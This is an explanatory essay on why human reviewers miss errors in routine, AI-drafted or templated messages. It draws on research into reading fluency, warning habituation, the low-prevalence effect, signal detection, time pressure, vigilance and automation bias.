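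Official figures show no clear jump in losses from business email compromise, the fraud most relevant here, as language models came into everyday use. In this fraud, someone poses as a manager or supplier, often to get an employee to send money. Losses reported to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center were about $2.7 billion in 2022, $2.9 billion in 2023 and $2.8 billion in 2024. The 2024 total came from 21,442 complaints, an average of about $129,000 each. These figures cover only reported cases and don't measure how well the messages were written. Better defences could also have hidden an increase in convincing attempts.

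Once reviewers stop treating awkward English as a warning sign, they will hold up fewer messages from honest people who make mistakes in a second language. But they need another check to replace it, such as confirming a change of bank details by calling a number already on file.

### Can reviewers learn to stop trusting ease?

Training experiments suggest that people can learn to stop treating ease of reading as a sign of truth, though some kinds of ease are harder to unlearn than others. In *The differential effects of fluency due to repetition*, Silva, Garcia-Marques and Mello (2016) taught participants to associate ease with falsehood. Participants learned this less readily when the ease came from repetition than when it came from colour contrast. Reviewers of routine messages may therefore find the habit hard to unlearn, since much of the ease they experience comes from having read nearly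 the same thing before.

Milička and colleagues found that immediate feedback helped people tell AI text from human text. Participants picked the human-written passage from each pair, and half of them learned after each choice whether they were right. The group that got feedback chose correctly 65% of the time, ten percentage points more than the others, and relied less on the assumption that easier-to-read passages were human. This took only 20 pairs, and no one told them what to look for.

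A reviewer rarely finds out quickly that a draft she approved was wrong. She may approve a reply that gives a customer incorrect information about a kettle, and the error may not surface until the customer tries to return the kettle three weeks later. By then she has approved thousands of other drafts, and the complaint may go to someone else.

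## Why do reviewers read familiar text less closely?

A reviewer who opens the forty-first notice from the same template already knows most of what it contains. She reads it faster than the first and looks directly at fewer of its words, so she may skip a word that someone has changed.

Familiarity can also help a reviewer. Someone who already knows what a passage means has more attention left for finding mistakes, and in some experiments people found errors more easily in passages they knew. But a reviewer benefits only if she uses that attention to check the text instead of moving on to the next item.

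### How often do readers skip predictable words?

Readers' eyes move across a line of print in jumps, with short pauses, called fixations, between them. Psychologists count a word as skipped if the eyes jump over it. A word's length and predictability both affect how often readers skip it.

To measure how predictable a word is, researchers ask people to continue an unfinished sentence. For example, most people can guess that a boy who goes outside on a breezy day is going to fly a kite. The share of people who supply a particular word is its cloze probability. *Prediction in reading* (Wong, Reichle and Veldre, 2024) describes two early experiments by Ehrlich and Rayner in which readers skipped words with a high cloze probability more often than words with a low one. When readers did look at a predictable word, they spent less time on it. Many later studies have found the same.

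Predictability makes only a small difference to how people read a single word. *Predictability effects during reading comprehension are not modulated* found that readers skipped 39% of predictable words and 37% of unpredictable ones. In *Oral reading promotes predictive processing in Chinese sentence reading*, Chinese readers spent about 28 milliseconds less in total on a predictable word. Arabic readers may not skip predictable words more often. In *Effects of word predictability on eye movements during Arabic reading*, they skipped 7.2% of the predictable words and 7.8% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

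In the experiment with the 39% and 37% figures, distraction had a larger effect than predictability. Participants skipped 42% of the tracked words when they had to remember the positions of five squares while reading, compared with 34% when they had nothing to remember. A reviewer who is still thinking about the previous case may also skip more words.

*On forward inferences of fast and slow readers* found that both fast and slow readers skipped words more often as the words became more predictable. The slow readers also became more likely to look at a word only once.

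These experiments probably understate the effect of a template. Wong and colleagues point out that most natural text is only weakly or moderately predictable. A reviewer who has read forty copies of a notice, however, can predict nearly all of it. Studies of rereading are a closer match. *Déjà Vu?* (2025) summarises earlier work which found that people tend to read faster and skip more words the second time they read a text. *The Effect of Surprisal on Reading Times in Information Seeking* (2024) also reviews this research and notes that readers' eyes make longer jumps.

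A reader can still take in a word she skips, because she sees a little way ahead of the point she is looking at. The Arabic study treated six letters as the limit for a useful preview. She might notice from the corner of her eye that a word has become much longer, but she is less likely to notice that "14 days" has become "30 days", because both take up the same space. None of these experiments changed a word in a text that people already knew, so we can't use them to estimate how many such changes a reviewer would miss.

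### Does knowing a text hide its errors?

Proofreading experiments measure more directly whether people find errors. In *Proofreading familiar text* (1983), Levy studied how knowing a passage affects people's ability to see visual errors when they reread it. Levy and Begin then removed a possible flaw in the design of those experiments and found that people detected errors faster and more accurately in familiar texts.

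Levy and Begin concluded that the proofreaders got faster by analysing the words and their meaning more efficiently, not by skimming. They favour the explanation that a familiar passage takes less mental effort to understand, which leaves more for finding errors.

Familiarity with a text may help a reader who is deliberately searching for errors, but hurt one who only wants to confirm that a draft looks normal. Familiar text takes less effort to read. A proofreader's whole task is to find errors, so she has a reason to use the saved effort to look for them. A reviewer with 200 drafts left has a reason to use it on the next draft.

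The type of error also matters. In two eye-tracking experiments, *Revisiting the self-generation effect in proofreading* found that people missed wrong words more often than misspellings. They also missed more errors in function words, such as "of" or "not", than in words that carry more of the content. An error in a function word can reverse a sentence's meaning. If a draft says "your refund is now available" where the writer meant "not available", the sentence makes sense and every word is spelled correctly, so a spellchecker would miss the error too.

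In these experiments, fluid intelligence (the ability to solve unfamiliar problems) predicted how well people proofread, but reading comprehension, working memory capacity and processing speed did not. An organisation that picks its best readers as reviewers may therefore gain less than it expects.

Many writers believe that they are bad at proofreading their own work. The usual explanation is that a writer knows her text so well that she sees what she expects to see. Daneman and Stainton (1993), in *The Generation Effect in Reading and Proofreading*, looked for experimental evidence of this handicap by having people write texts and then proofread. *Revisiting the self-generation effect in proofreading* tested for it again and found none in its first experiment. In the second, participants studied their own text until they were overfamiliar with it, and they showed a weak effect in the expected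 direction that wasn't statistically significant.

That leaves little reason to assume that a reviewer who wrote the template herself will miss more than a colleague who didn't. But if she misunderstood the returns policy when she wrote it, she will probably misunderstand it again when she checks the draft, and may miss the error for that reason.

### What happens when the same warning keeps coming back?

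Reviewers of routine messages mostly find nothing wrong, so research on computer security warnings fits their situation better than research on proofreaders, who expect to find errors. A warning interrupts someone who is trying to do something else. She has to click a button to continue, and usually nothing visible happens whichever one she chooses. Over time she responds to warnings less, an effect called habituation.

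In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues scanned people's brains while they looked at warnings. Activity in visual processing areas dropped sharply the second time a warning appeared and fell further with later repetitions.

According to the theory behind this research, the brain forms a model of a new stimulus and unconsciously compares later stimuli with it. If they match, the person relies on the model and pays less attention to the stimulus itself. A reviewer who has seen a notice many times would then respond partly to her memory of the earlier ones.

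In *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018), Vance, Jenkins and colleagues tracked habituation to security warnings over a working week. Each day, 15 people lay in a scanner and looked at 260 images, including security warnings, for three seconds each. They rated how serious each warning was. The average number of eye fixations per warning fell by about 19%, from 9.1 on the first day to 7.35 on the fifth. The researchers added new images each day to distinguish habituation from tiredness. Attention recovered only partly overnight.

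Fewer fixations don't necessarily lead to worse decisions, so Vance and colleagues also ran a three-week field experiment with 102 students. They built an app store and asked the students to install three apps on their own phones every weekday and rank them. Before each installation, a warning listed what the app would be allowed to do. Four permissions were off limits, including deleting the user's photos and charging purchases to the user's credit card. The students had passed a quiz on these permissions and knew they might lose course credit if they reviewed too many apps that requested them.

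Over 15 working days, students whose warnings always had the same design went from rejecting 87% of the risky apps to rejecting 55%, although they saw fewer than five warnings a day on average. The statistical model's estimates show a more gradual decline, with a typical student rejecting about 89% of risky apps at first and about 73% after forty warnings.

Rarity can't explain this decline, because about 37% of the warnings listed a forbidden permission. The students may have become bored, or they may have come to think the apps were harmless because nothing bad happened. But boredom and apparent harmlessness should also have affected a second group, which did the same task with warnings whose appearance kept changing and still rejected 76% of risky apps at the end. The 21-point gap between the groups is therefore good evidence that the unchanging appearance caused part of the decline. The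 other explanations may account for the second group's decline from 87% to 76%.

Habituated people can also overlook a change in the message. Vance and colleagues summarise an experiment by Bravo-Lillo and others in which people saw a message repeatedly in a short time before its contents changed. Only 14% recognised the change immediately. In a follow-up, showing the message more often cut that share by about two-thirds.

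Ordinary web users showed a similar pattern in 2013. Google's Chrome browser warned people when it couldn't verify a site's security certificate, the digital document used to confirm the site's identity. The most common warning was about certificates from an issuer that Chrome didn't trust. Users clicked through 49% of these warnings within 1.7 seconds, but took 2.7 seconds to click through half of the rarer warnings about expired certificates. They also clicked through the common warning more often, 82% of the time compared with 57% for expired certificates.

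Those users may have been making a sensible judgement. Badly configured websites often set off certificate warnings, and people may have learned that the common certificate warning was usually a false alarm. They still heeded other warnings, clicking through fewer than a quarter of Chrome's warnings about malicious software and phishing. A quick click is weak evidence of habituation unless other evidence shows that the person would have decided differently if they had paid more attention.

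### Can harmless messages dull the response to a serious one?

A reviewer may pay little attention to a message she has never seen before if it looks like others she has learned to dismiss. *The Fog of Warnings* (Vance, Eargle and colleagues, 2019) tested this with 600 people who thought they were sorting pictures of Batman from live websites into cartoons and photographs. After each picture, a small box showed their score, and they had to click "continue" to dismiss it. Some people saw a security warning in place of the first score box, while others saw it only after they had dismissed fourteen.

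One of the warnings asked for permission to see the user's location and looked much like the score box. About 25% of the people who saw it first clicked through, compared with about 46% of those who saw it after fourteen score boxes. For a slightly less similar warning about installing a browser add-on, the share rose from about 25% to 39%, though the evidence for that increase is weaker. The share did not change significantly for two messages that looked quite different from the score box, one about saving a program and the other about opening a spreadsheet with macros.

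To rule out fatigue, the researchers showed some participants a picture of a yellow duck instead of a warning. People dismissed the duck no faster after fourteen score boxes than after none, so they hadn't simply become tired or started clicking through everything the same way. Vance and colleagues acknowledge, however, that practice at the task could still explain some of the faster responses.

The comparison between warnings is harder to interpret than the comparison over time, because the warnings differed in content as well as appearance. People might be more willing to share their location than to save an unknown program, whatever the box looks like. A stronger test would show the same request in boxes with different designs.

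A later paper with the same main title, *The Fog of Warnings* (2025), reports two field experiments and a brain-imaging experiment on this problem. It concludes that habituation spreads less when warnings look different from ordinary notifications or require a different response. It also argues that the spread is unconscious, so it can happen even when people know the difference between a warning and a notification.

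If the same thing happens in an approval workflow, the shop's 199 harmless replies could affect how the reviewer reads a message on a different subject. Suppose the next message in the queue admits that a kettle gave a customer an electric shock, and it has the same layout, greeting and buttons as a reply about a return label. The reviewer knows that an injury is more serious than a return, but that knowledge can't help her until she notices the word "shock".

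### From a warning box to a page of prose

None of these warning experiments used messages of several paragraphs. People may recognise a warning box by its appearance before reading a word, but a reviewer usually has to read at least part of a longer message to find out what it is about. Warnings also interrupt people who are doing something else, whereas reviewing messages is the reviewer's job. Both differences suggest that habituation will be weaker in a review queue.

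The app-store experiment most closely resembles reviewing routine drafts because the list of permissions changed from one warning to the next while the design stayed the same. The students knew exactly what to look for and had a reason to look, yet they missed more as the weeks went on. But they were checking only a few short lines. In a long message, the fault could be anywhere, so an inattentive reader could miss it more easily.

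Reviewers will probably learn to skip the parts of a message that repeat exactly, as warnings do, such as the greeting, the standard paragraphs and the sign-off. They may still read the customer's name and the details of her complaint carefully, since these change every time. Reading this way can be efficient, and Utah's judges defended skipping the standard wording in warrant requests on similar grounds. It fails when someone changes a part that the reviewer believes is fixed.

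Levy and Begin's results are a reason not to assume that every reviewer gets worse with experience. A reviewer who knows the template and looks for changes may do better than a newcomer, who first has to work out what everything means. To test this, researchers would need to give reviewers realistic messages for weeks, with errors planted in both the standard and the variable parts.

### One wrong digit in the forty-first notice

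Suppose a company rents a warehouse, and an accounts clerk approves the same payment notice each month:

> Please pay this month's warehouse rent of £4,180 to Harlow Estates, account number 60418327. Payment is due on the first working day of the month.

She has approved forty of these. In the forty-first, someone has changed the 8 in the account number to a 3, by mistake or to divert the money, so it now reads 60413327. The number still has eight digits, the payee and the amount are right, and the other 24 words are the same as before.

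| What the clerk does | What she finds |
|---|---|
| Recognises the layout and approves | The usual rent notice |
| Checks the payee and amount | Both are correct |
| Looks for spelling mistakes or odd phrasing | There are none |
| Reads every word once | An account number where one belongs |
| Compares each digit with the landlord's record | A 3 where the record has an 8 |

A full reading would take her about six seconds at the average speed, and it probably wouldn't help. Even if she looks straight at the number, she will see the error only if she remembers all eight digits or has the correct number in front of her. After forty notices, she may recognise it as "the landlord's account number" without knowing what the fifth digit should be.

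The wrong account number also doesn't stand out the way a misspelled word does, because any eight digits can look like an account number. A reviewer can catch the error only by checking the number against the landlord's record, which isn't in the notice.

When the first notice arrived, the clerk had never paid this landlord, so she had good reason to check the account number against the lease. Each month that the payment went through without trouble gave her less reason to check again. By the forty-first notice, she may feel that she has already checked this number, although she checked only the one in the first notice.

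## What do volume, haste and rare errors do to a reviewer?

A reviewer with a long queue usually has little time for each item, hours of checking ahead of her, and few faulty items to find. These conditions tend to occur together, but they do different kinds of harm. If the shop hired a second reviewer and split the queue, each would have more time per draft and a shorter spell of checking. But 97% of the drafts would still be sound, and that alone could make both reviewers miss a larger share of the faulty ones than if faults were common.

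### Do people miss more when there is less to find?

Most of the evidence comes from visual search, in which people decide whether a cluttered picture contains a target. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, asked people to find tools among overlapping, semi-transparent photographs of other objects. Participants missed 7% of targets when half the pictures contained one and 30% when only 1% did, according to the summary in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. In a run of 4,000 trials with targets in 1% of the pictures, they missed 41%. When some targets were more common than others, people missed 11% of the common ones, 25% of the rarer ones and 52% of the very rare ones.

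When people search pictures for a target that is rarely there, they miss a larger share of the targets than when targets are common. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. It occurs even without a deadline, when people can look at each picture for as long as they want.

Detection can drop steeply when targets are extremely rare. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes data that Stephen Mitroff and Adam Biggs took from a baggage-screening game. Players spotted 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. The rare and common items were different objects, so part of the gap could come from some being easier to recognise than others.

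Screening email is closer to the reviewer's work. In *Hacking The Human*, Sawyer and Hancock (2018) gave people a simulated clerical job with 300 emails containing sensitive personal information. Malicious messages made up 1%, 5% or 20% of the total. Attacks were significantly more likely to succeed at 1%, and accuracy fell along a logarithmic curve as they became rarer. On such a curve, equal proportional cuts in frequency reduce accuracy by equal amounts, so the fivefold drop from 5% to 1% reduces accuracy more than the fourfold drop from 20% to 5%.

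At the 1% attack rate, each participant saw only three attacks, so one miss changed that person's catch rate by 33 percentage points. The result depends on averaging over many people and is weak evidence about any one of them.

Sawyer and Hancock describe a "prevalence paradox" in which people become worse at catching attacks as software removes more of them. Suppose 500 of an employee's 10,000 messages are malicious and she misses 20% of them, so 100 get through. Her company then installs a filter that removes 400, leaving attacks at about 1% of her messages, and her miss rate doubles to 40%. Now 40 get through, which is fewer than before but twice the 20 a manager would expect if her miss rate had stayed the same.

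### Are experts immune?

Training doesn't remove the effect. Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013), in *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners*, found it in people whose job was to find weapons in luggage.

The most realistic test took place in a hospital. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 100 old mammograms, half of which showed cancer, to the normal work of a breast-screening service over nine months. This raised the share of cases with cancer from about 0.3% to about 1%. None of the 14 radiologists reported recognising an added case. Six of them later read the same 100 mammograms in a single laboratory session.

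The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic but 12% in the laboratory, where half the cases were cancers. All six laboratory readers found seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, so those seven were not too faint to see.

The clinic and the laboratory differed in more than how common cancer was. Evans and colleagues reasonably argue that motivation should have been higher in the clinic, where the patients seemed real, but people may also look harder when they know researchers are testing them. A cleaner experiment is hardly possible, because radiologists would notice if half the mammograms in a working clinic showed cancer, and nobody could ask them to read thousands of extra normal ones in a laboratory.

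### How rarity changes the best decision

A careful reviewer can still miss an error. Signal detection theory, a mathematical model of decisions under uncertainty, has separate measures for how well someone can tell faulty items from sound ones and how much evidence she requires before rejecting one.

We can model a reviewer as feeling some degree of suspicion about every draft. Her suspicion averages 0 for sound drafts and higher for faulty ones. In both cases it follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The curves overlap, so some sound drafts look worse to her than some faulty ones. The distance between the averages is her sensitivity, d′ ("d prime"). Her decision threshold is the level of suspicion at which she sends a draft back.

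The best place for the threshold depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely a given level of suspicion is from a faulty draft than from a sound one. If correct decisions cost nothing, she should reject a draft when that ratio exceeds

(share of sound drafts ÷ share of faulty drafts) × (cost of a false rejection ÷ cost of a miss).

On the suspicion scale, this puts the threshold at d′/2 + ln(ratio)/d′, where ln is the natural logarithm.

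For a reviewer with a d′ of 2 who considers the two mistakes equally bad, the required ratio is 1 when half the drafts are faulty. The threshold is then 1, midway between the two averages. About 84% of faulty drafts and 16% of sound ones fall above it.

If 1% of the drafts are faulty, the required ratio is 99. The natural logarithm of 99 is about 4.6, so the threshold rises to 1 + 4.6/2, or 3.3. That is 1.3 standard deviations above the average for a faulty draft, so only about 10% of the faulty drafts are suspicious enough to reach it, even though her ability hasn't changed.

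The strict threshold does reduce the total number of mistakes. In 10,000 drafts with 100 faulty ones, she would pass about 90 of the faulty ones and wrongly reject five sound ones. With the old threshold, she would pass only 16 faulty drafts but reject nearly 1,600 sound ones. However, approving all 10,000 unread would produce 100 mistakes, hardly more than the roughly 95 she makes with the strict threshold. If a miss really does no more harm than a false rejection, there is almost no reason to review the queue.

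A miss usually does more harm than a false rejection. If it does 99 times as much, this offsets the rarity of faults, the required ratio returns to 1, and she should again catch 84% of them. She would also send back about 19 sound drafts for every fault she caught. An organisation that wants to catch most of its rare faults must accept those false rejections or give its reviewers better evidence.

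| d′ | Faulty drafts | Cost of a miss relative to a false rejection | Best catch rate | Sound drafts rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 1 | 84% | 16% |
| 2 | 1% | 1 | 10% | 0.05% |
| 2 | 1% | 99 | 84% | 16% |
| 2 | 3% | 1 | 23% | 0.3% |
| 2 | 3% | 10 | 66% | 6% |
| 1 | 3% | 10 | 25% | 5% |
| 4 | 1% | 1 | 80% | 0.08% |

"Best" here means the catch rate that goes with the lowest total cost.

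### Do people really move their thresholds?

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications on visual search. When targets were rare, people's thresholds for reporting one became much stricter, by an average of 1.8 standard deviations. Their sensitivity showed no reliable change.

The true shift may be smaller. The less precise studies reported the largest effects, which often happens when journals favour striking results. Caruso and colleagues also could get usable data for fewer than half of the roughly 140 qualifying comparisons.

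The shift was larger in experiments where people learned after every picture whether they were right. When targets are rare, that feedback mostly confirms that there was nothing to find. Reviewers rarely get such prompt feedback, so laboratory results may overstate the effect on them.

In some tasks, the reverse happens. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments in which people sorted items into categories without feedback. As one category became rarer, people began to include borderline cases they had previously left out. A reviewer who hardly ever sees a wrong promise might start sending back drafts for an awkward greeting. Reviewers are partly searching for a specific fault and partly judging whether the whole reply is acceptable, so it isn't clear which pattern to expect.

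People don't set their thresholds exactly as the formula recommends, either. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, rewards for finding rare targets reduced the low-prevalence effect, but how often a target appeared still had a larger effect. The radiologists clearly did treat a missed cancer as worse than a false alarm, since they flagged 20% of the cancer-free test cases in the clinic even though cancers are so rare.

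### What can a low catch rate prove?

Since a careful reader with a strict threshold also misses most rare faults, a catch rate of 10% doesn't show that a reviewer skimmed. The false rejections help to separate the possibilities. Sensitivity can be calculated as

d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false rejection rate),

where z converts a percentage into the corresponding position on a bell curve.

Suppose two reviewers each handle 10,000 drafts, including 100 seeded errors, and each catches ten of the errors. The first wrongly rejects five sound drafts, and the second wrongly rejects 495. The first has a d′ of about 2, which means she can tell faulty drafts from sound ones. She misses most errors because she rejects a draft only when she is nearly certain. The second has a d′ of about 0.4, which means he can hardly tell them apart. He may be skimming, or he may read every word without knowing the returns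 policy.

Applied to the mammograms, the same formula gives a d′ of about 1.4 in the clinic and 1.8 in the laboratory. These figures are rough because Evans and colleagues treated all 14 radiologists in the clinic as a single reader. Still, the radiologists may have been less able to tell which mammograms showed cancer in the clinic, as well as demanding more evidence there.

A reviewer can have a high d′ and still leave most drafts unread. Someone who reads one draft in ten perfectly and approves the other nine unread will catch about 10% of the faults and reject almost no sound drafts. Those two rates look just like those of the careful reader with the strict threshold.

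The errors that reviewers miss would show which of them read closely. A careful reader catches the obvious errors but approves the doubtful ones, while someone who opens only one text in ten also approves nine-tenths of the obvious errors. An organisation could therefore seed errors that range from obvious to subtle. It would have to add them slowly, as Evans and colleagues did, because a burst of errors would raise their prevalence and so change the behaviour being measured.

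It could also ask reviewers, for a few days, to flag anything even slightly doubtful and promise that false alarms won't count against them. A careful reader should then catch a much larger share of errors. A skimmer would mostly flag more sound drafts, because she can't suspect an error in a sentence she hasn't read.

A record of what appeared on the screen would be more direct. In *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey had participants uncover parts of each image with the mouse, which let the researchers track how much each person had uncovered before deciding. A review screen could likewise reveal a draft one paragraph at a time, though a reviewer might not read every paragraph shown.

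Rarity may cause skimming as well as caution. Caruso and colleagues describe a model with two thresholds, one for how much evidence a person needs to call something a target and one for how long she searches before giving up. If she expects to find nothing, she may give up sooner. Eye-tracking studies support both parts of the model. People often miss rare targets because they never look straight at them, and when they do look, they are more likely to dismiss a rare target than a common one.

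The strict-threshold defence also works only for uncertain evidence, such as whether a reply sounds too blunt. The fifth digit of the account number either matches the landlord's record or doesn't, and the clerk can tell by comparing them. A direct comparison gives her a far higher d′, and even a d′ of 4 raises the best catch rate at 1% prevalence from 10% to 80%. If she misses a wrong digit with the record in front of her, she almost certainly didn't compare the two properly.

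### Less time for each item

Haste mainly reduces the evidence a reviewer has when she decides. In *Human performance consequences of automated decision aids* (2022), Tobias Rieger and Dietrich Manzey asked people to inspect X-ray images of luggage for either 4.5 or 9 seconds. Some worked alone, others with a computer aid of high or low reliability. Time pressure made decisions worse. The aid could reduce this harm only when it gave its advice after the person had made her own assessment. In most cases, the person and the aid together performed worse than the aid would have alone.

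*Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure* used a task more like approving a draft. A system proposed which uninhabited vehicle to send on a mission, and people had either 25 or 12 seconds to accept or reject its proposal. The shop's reviewer also has 12 seconds per draft when she is short of time. With less time, people used the system's advice less accurately and reported a heavier workload. More information about the system's reasoning improved their decisions, but they had to process it within the same time limit, and the shorter deadline still reduced their accuracy.

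Pace can have a similar effect on people watching for cyberattacks. In *Cyber Vigilance*, Sawyer reports that performance got worse as events came faster and as the events worth reporting became rarer.

However, slowing reviewers down may not remove the effect of rarity. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes earlier experiments in which forcing people to respond more slowly did not improve their detection of rare targets. Caruso and colleagues cite another study in which a forced delay did reduce the threshold shift, so the evidence is mixed. In their own analysis, the shift was about as large in experiments with short time limits as in those with none. Those experiments often used simpler pictures, though, which could have hidden a difference.

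Haste and rare faults do the most harm when they occur together. At the shop, 3% of drafts are faulty. Suppose missing a fault is ten times as bad as rejecting a sound draft. A reviewer with a d′ of 2 should catch about six of the nine faults in the queue and send back about 16 sound drafts. If haste halves her d′ to 1, her best policy would catch only about two faults. If the two mistakes are equally bad, her best policy at that lower d′ is to approve practically everything, because almost nothing she can see in 12 seconds outweighs the odds that the draft is sound.

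That reviewer could be behaving sensibly and still be useless as a safeguard. Telling her to be stricter would produce many false rejections. She needs more time or an easier way to compare the draft with the policy.

### Long spells of checking

During the Second World War, Britain's Royal Air Force worried that radar operators were missing signals as their shifts went on. The psychologist Norman Mackworth studied the problem with a clock-like dial whose pointer moved one step each second and occasionally jumped two. People watched it for two hours and had to report the double jumps. They missed about 16% in the first half-hour and 26% to 28% in each later half-hour. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement.

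Most of the decline came early in the two-hour watch, so a single break in the middle would come after much of it had already happened.

Part of the decline may be another threshold shift. As people learn during a watch that signals are rare, they report fewer real signals but also raise fewer false alarms. Raja Parasuraman argued in 1979 that sensitivity falls mainly when events arrive quickly and people must compare each one with a standard held in memory. Quickly checking drafts against a remembered returns policy fits that description fairly well.

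But Mackworth's signals vanished within moments, while a draft stays on the screen. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* makes the same distinction between vigilance experiments and medical screening, where an image stays until the expert moves on. A reviewer whose mind drifts can reread the paragraph, but only if she notices the lapse.

Mind wandering might explain much of the low-prevalence effect. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, had people search for a coloured T among Ls in 1,420 displays. The T appeared in 10% of the displays for some participants and 50% for others. After a quarter of the displays, participants reported whether they had been thinking about the search or something else. The final analysis covered 60 people.

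Participants missed more targets when their minds had wandered. On displays that contained a T, participants in the low-prevalence group also reported more mind wandering. Statistical models that included mind wandering but left out prevalence predicted the misses at least as well as models that included both. Dewis and colleagues still do not conclude that prevalence has no direct effect, partly because the models performed similarly and partly because two decades of other work suggests that it does have one.

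The two groups showed no clear difference in mind wandering on displays without a T. If rarity bores people, their minds should wander just as much before these displays, since they can't know in advance which kind is coming. Participants reported whether their minds had wandered after each search, so finding a T may have made them more likely to say that they had been concentrating. In that case, some of the reported wandering would be a result of the miss and not its cause. An independent measure of attention, such as eye tracking, would help to settle this.

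### Did tired judges refuse parole?

Many people would attribute a careless approval at the end of the day to decision fatigue, the idea that making many decisions leaves a person less able or willing to think about the next one. The best-known evidence is *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (2011), in which Shai Danziger, Jonathan Levav and Liora Avnaim-Pesso analysed 1,112 rulings by eight Israeli judges, mostly on requests for parole. Each day had three sessions separated by food breaks. The share of favourable rulings fell from about 65% at the start of a session to nearly zero at the end, then returned to about 65% after a break.

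Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard found that the order of cases wasn't random, which makes this evidence weaker than it would otherwise be. The boards tried to hear all the cases from one prison before taking a break, and prisoners without lawyers, who won parole less often, usually came last. Danziger and colleagues replied that the pattern remained when they took legal representation into account.

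Andreas Glöckner raised a different problem in 2016. Favourable rulings took about seven minutes and unfavourable ones about five. A judge who can guess how long a case will take may avoid starting a long one just before a break, which would leave more refusals at the end of the session. Glöckner's simulations showed that this planning could produce a downward trend in favourable rulings even if judges did not tire.

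The size of the effect is another reason for doubt. A fall from 65% to almost zero would mean that a prisoner's place in the morning's list nearly decided the outcome. Few psychological effects are anywhere near that strong, and lawyers who appeared before these boards every week would surely have noticed. The broader theory that self-control runs down with use has also done poorly in tests. Twenty-three laboratories repeated one of its standard experiments with more than 2,000 people, and the average effect, published in 2016, was close to zero.

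Reviewers may still get tired, but these problems make the parole study a poor basis for saying how much tiredness matters. The judges also supposedly became more likely to refuse parole, whereas the worry about reviewers is that they approve too much. Danziger and colleagues suggested that tired judges choose the easier option, which is to leave things as they are. This could explain excess approvals if approving is the easier option for reviewers. That may usually be true, but it is an extra assumption that the parole data can't test.

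The effect of long spells without a break could be tested far more easily in an approval workflow than in a court. The software would shuffle the queue, so that difficult drafts were no more likely to come late in a session, and plant errors of similar difficulty throughout the shift. If reviewers still caught a smaller share of these errors the longer they had gone without a break, the long spell of checking would be responsible. Comparing false rejections as well would show whether tired reviewers had become less able to see faults or only less willing to send a draft back.

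## How does skimming differ from choosing to rely on a machine?

Suppose two reviewers at the shop each approve the kettle reply after four seconds. The first glances at it, sees a polite message about a return, and approves it. The second doesn't read it, because she decided last month that the shop's drafting software is accurate enough for her to approve its replies unread. Both approvals look the same in the log, and the customer gets the same wrong promise.

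The two reviewers would probably react differently to news that the software had begun making more mistakes. The one who chose to rely on it should start reading, because she has lost her reason not to. The one who skims never had that reason, and she might skim a colleague's replies just as lightly, as Utah judges seem to have done with police officers' affidavits.

Much of the research on relying on machines comes from aviation, because pilots had to supervise computers long before people reviewed chatbot drafts. It suggests that people follow wrong advice for several reasons, and that deciding to trust the machine is only one of them.

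### Pilots, students and wrong advice

Airlines added many computers to cockpits in the 1980s and 1990s, partly to reduce human error. The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka noticed that the computers also led to new errors, and called the cause automation bias. *Automation Bias*, a paper they wrote with colleagues, describes it as using automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing", meaning that people rely on the computer's message instead of checking for themselves.

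People who rely on a machine can make two kinds of error. An error of commission is following its wrong advice, as when the reviewer approves the software's incorrect figure of 30 days. An error of omission is missing a problem because the machine didn't flag it. If the software marked risky drafts with a red dot, the reviewer would make this error by passing a faulty draft because it had no dot.

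Mosier and colleagues had professional pilots fly a simulator. At one point a message falsely reported an engine fire, while the other instruments showed a healthy engine. All the pilots shut the engine down, although they said in interviews that they wouldn't do so based on such a message. When explaining their decisions, pilots also tended to remember supporting signs that had never appeared.

In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka measured both kinds of error with 80 students on a simplified flying task. The students used a joystick to keep a moving target centred while watching gauges and a map. They had to press a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marker. Half had an aid that announced these events and recommended a response. It failed to announce six of the 100 events and gave wrong instructions on six other occasions. The students knew that the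 aid could fail and that the gauges and map were always right.

Students without the aid missed an average of 0.18 of the six unannounced events (3%), while students with it missed 2.44 (41%). Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions (about 65%), even though the correct reading was on the same screen.

Students who used the aid responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for those without it. Relying on the aid therefore helped on average, though students would have done better still by glancing at the gauges before following its advice.

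On average, the students underestimated the aid's reliability, guessing that it was right about 81% or 82% of the time when the true figure was 94%. Deliberate over-reliance, in the sense of trusting a system because one overestimates it, is therefore a poor explanation for their errors. Students who agreed more strongly that the aid let them off-load responsibility did make more errors of both kinds. But they answered that question after the session, so their answers may describe how they had behaved more than why.

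### Did they ignore the gauges or overrule them?

A student who follows a computer's wrong instruction may never have looked at the gauge, or she may have seen the conflict and believed the computer anyway. Skitka tried to separate these explanations by describing the conflict to people in writing, so that nobody could overlook it.

Seventy students imagined flying a plane with engine trouble. They received a computer instruction to turn off one engine, but the gauges showed that the other was failing. They made 18 choices, each time reading how often the computer and the gauges were right. They mostly followed whichever source was more reliable and showed no overall preference for the computer. Scenarios about a car and a nuclear reactor also produced no overall preference. Skitka concluded that people in the flying task had acted without checking the gauges. If they had been discounting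 the gauges, they should have done so on paper too.

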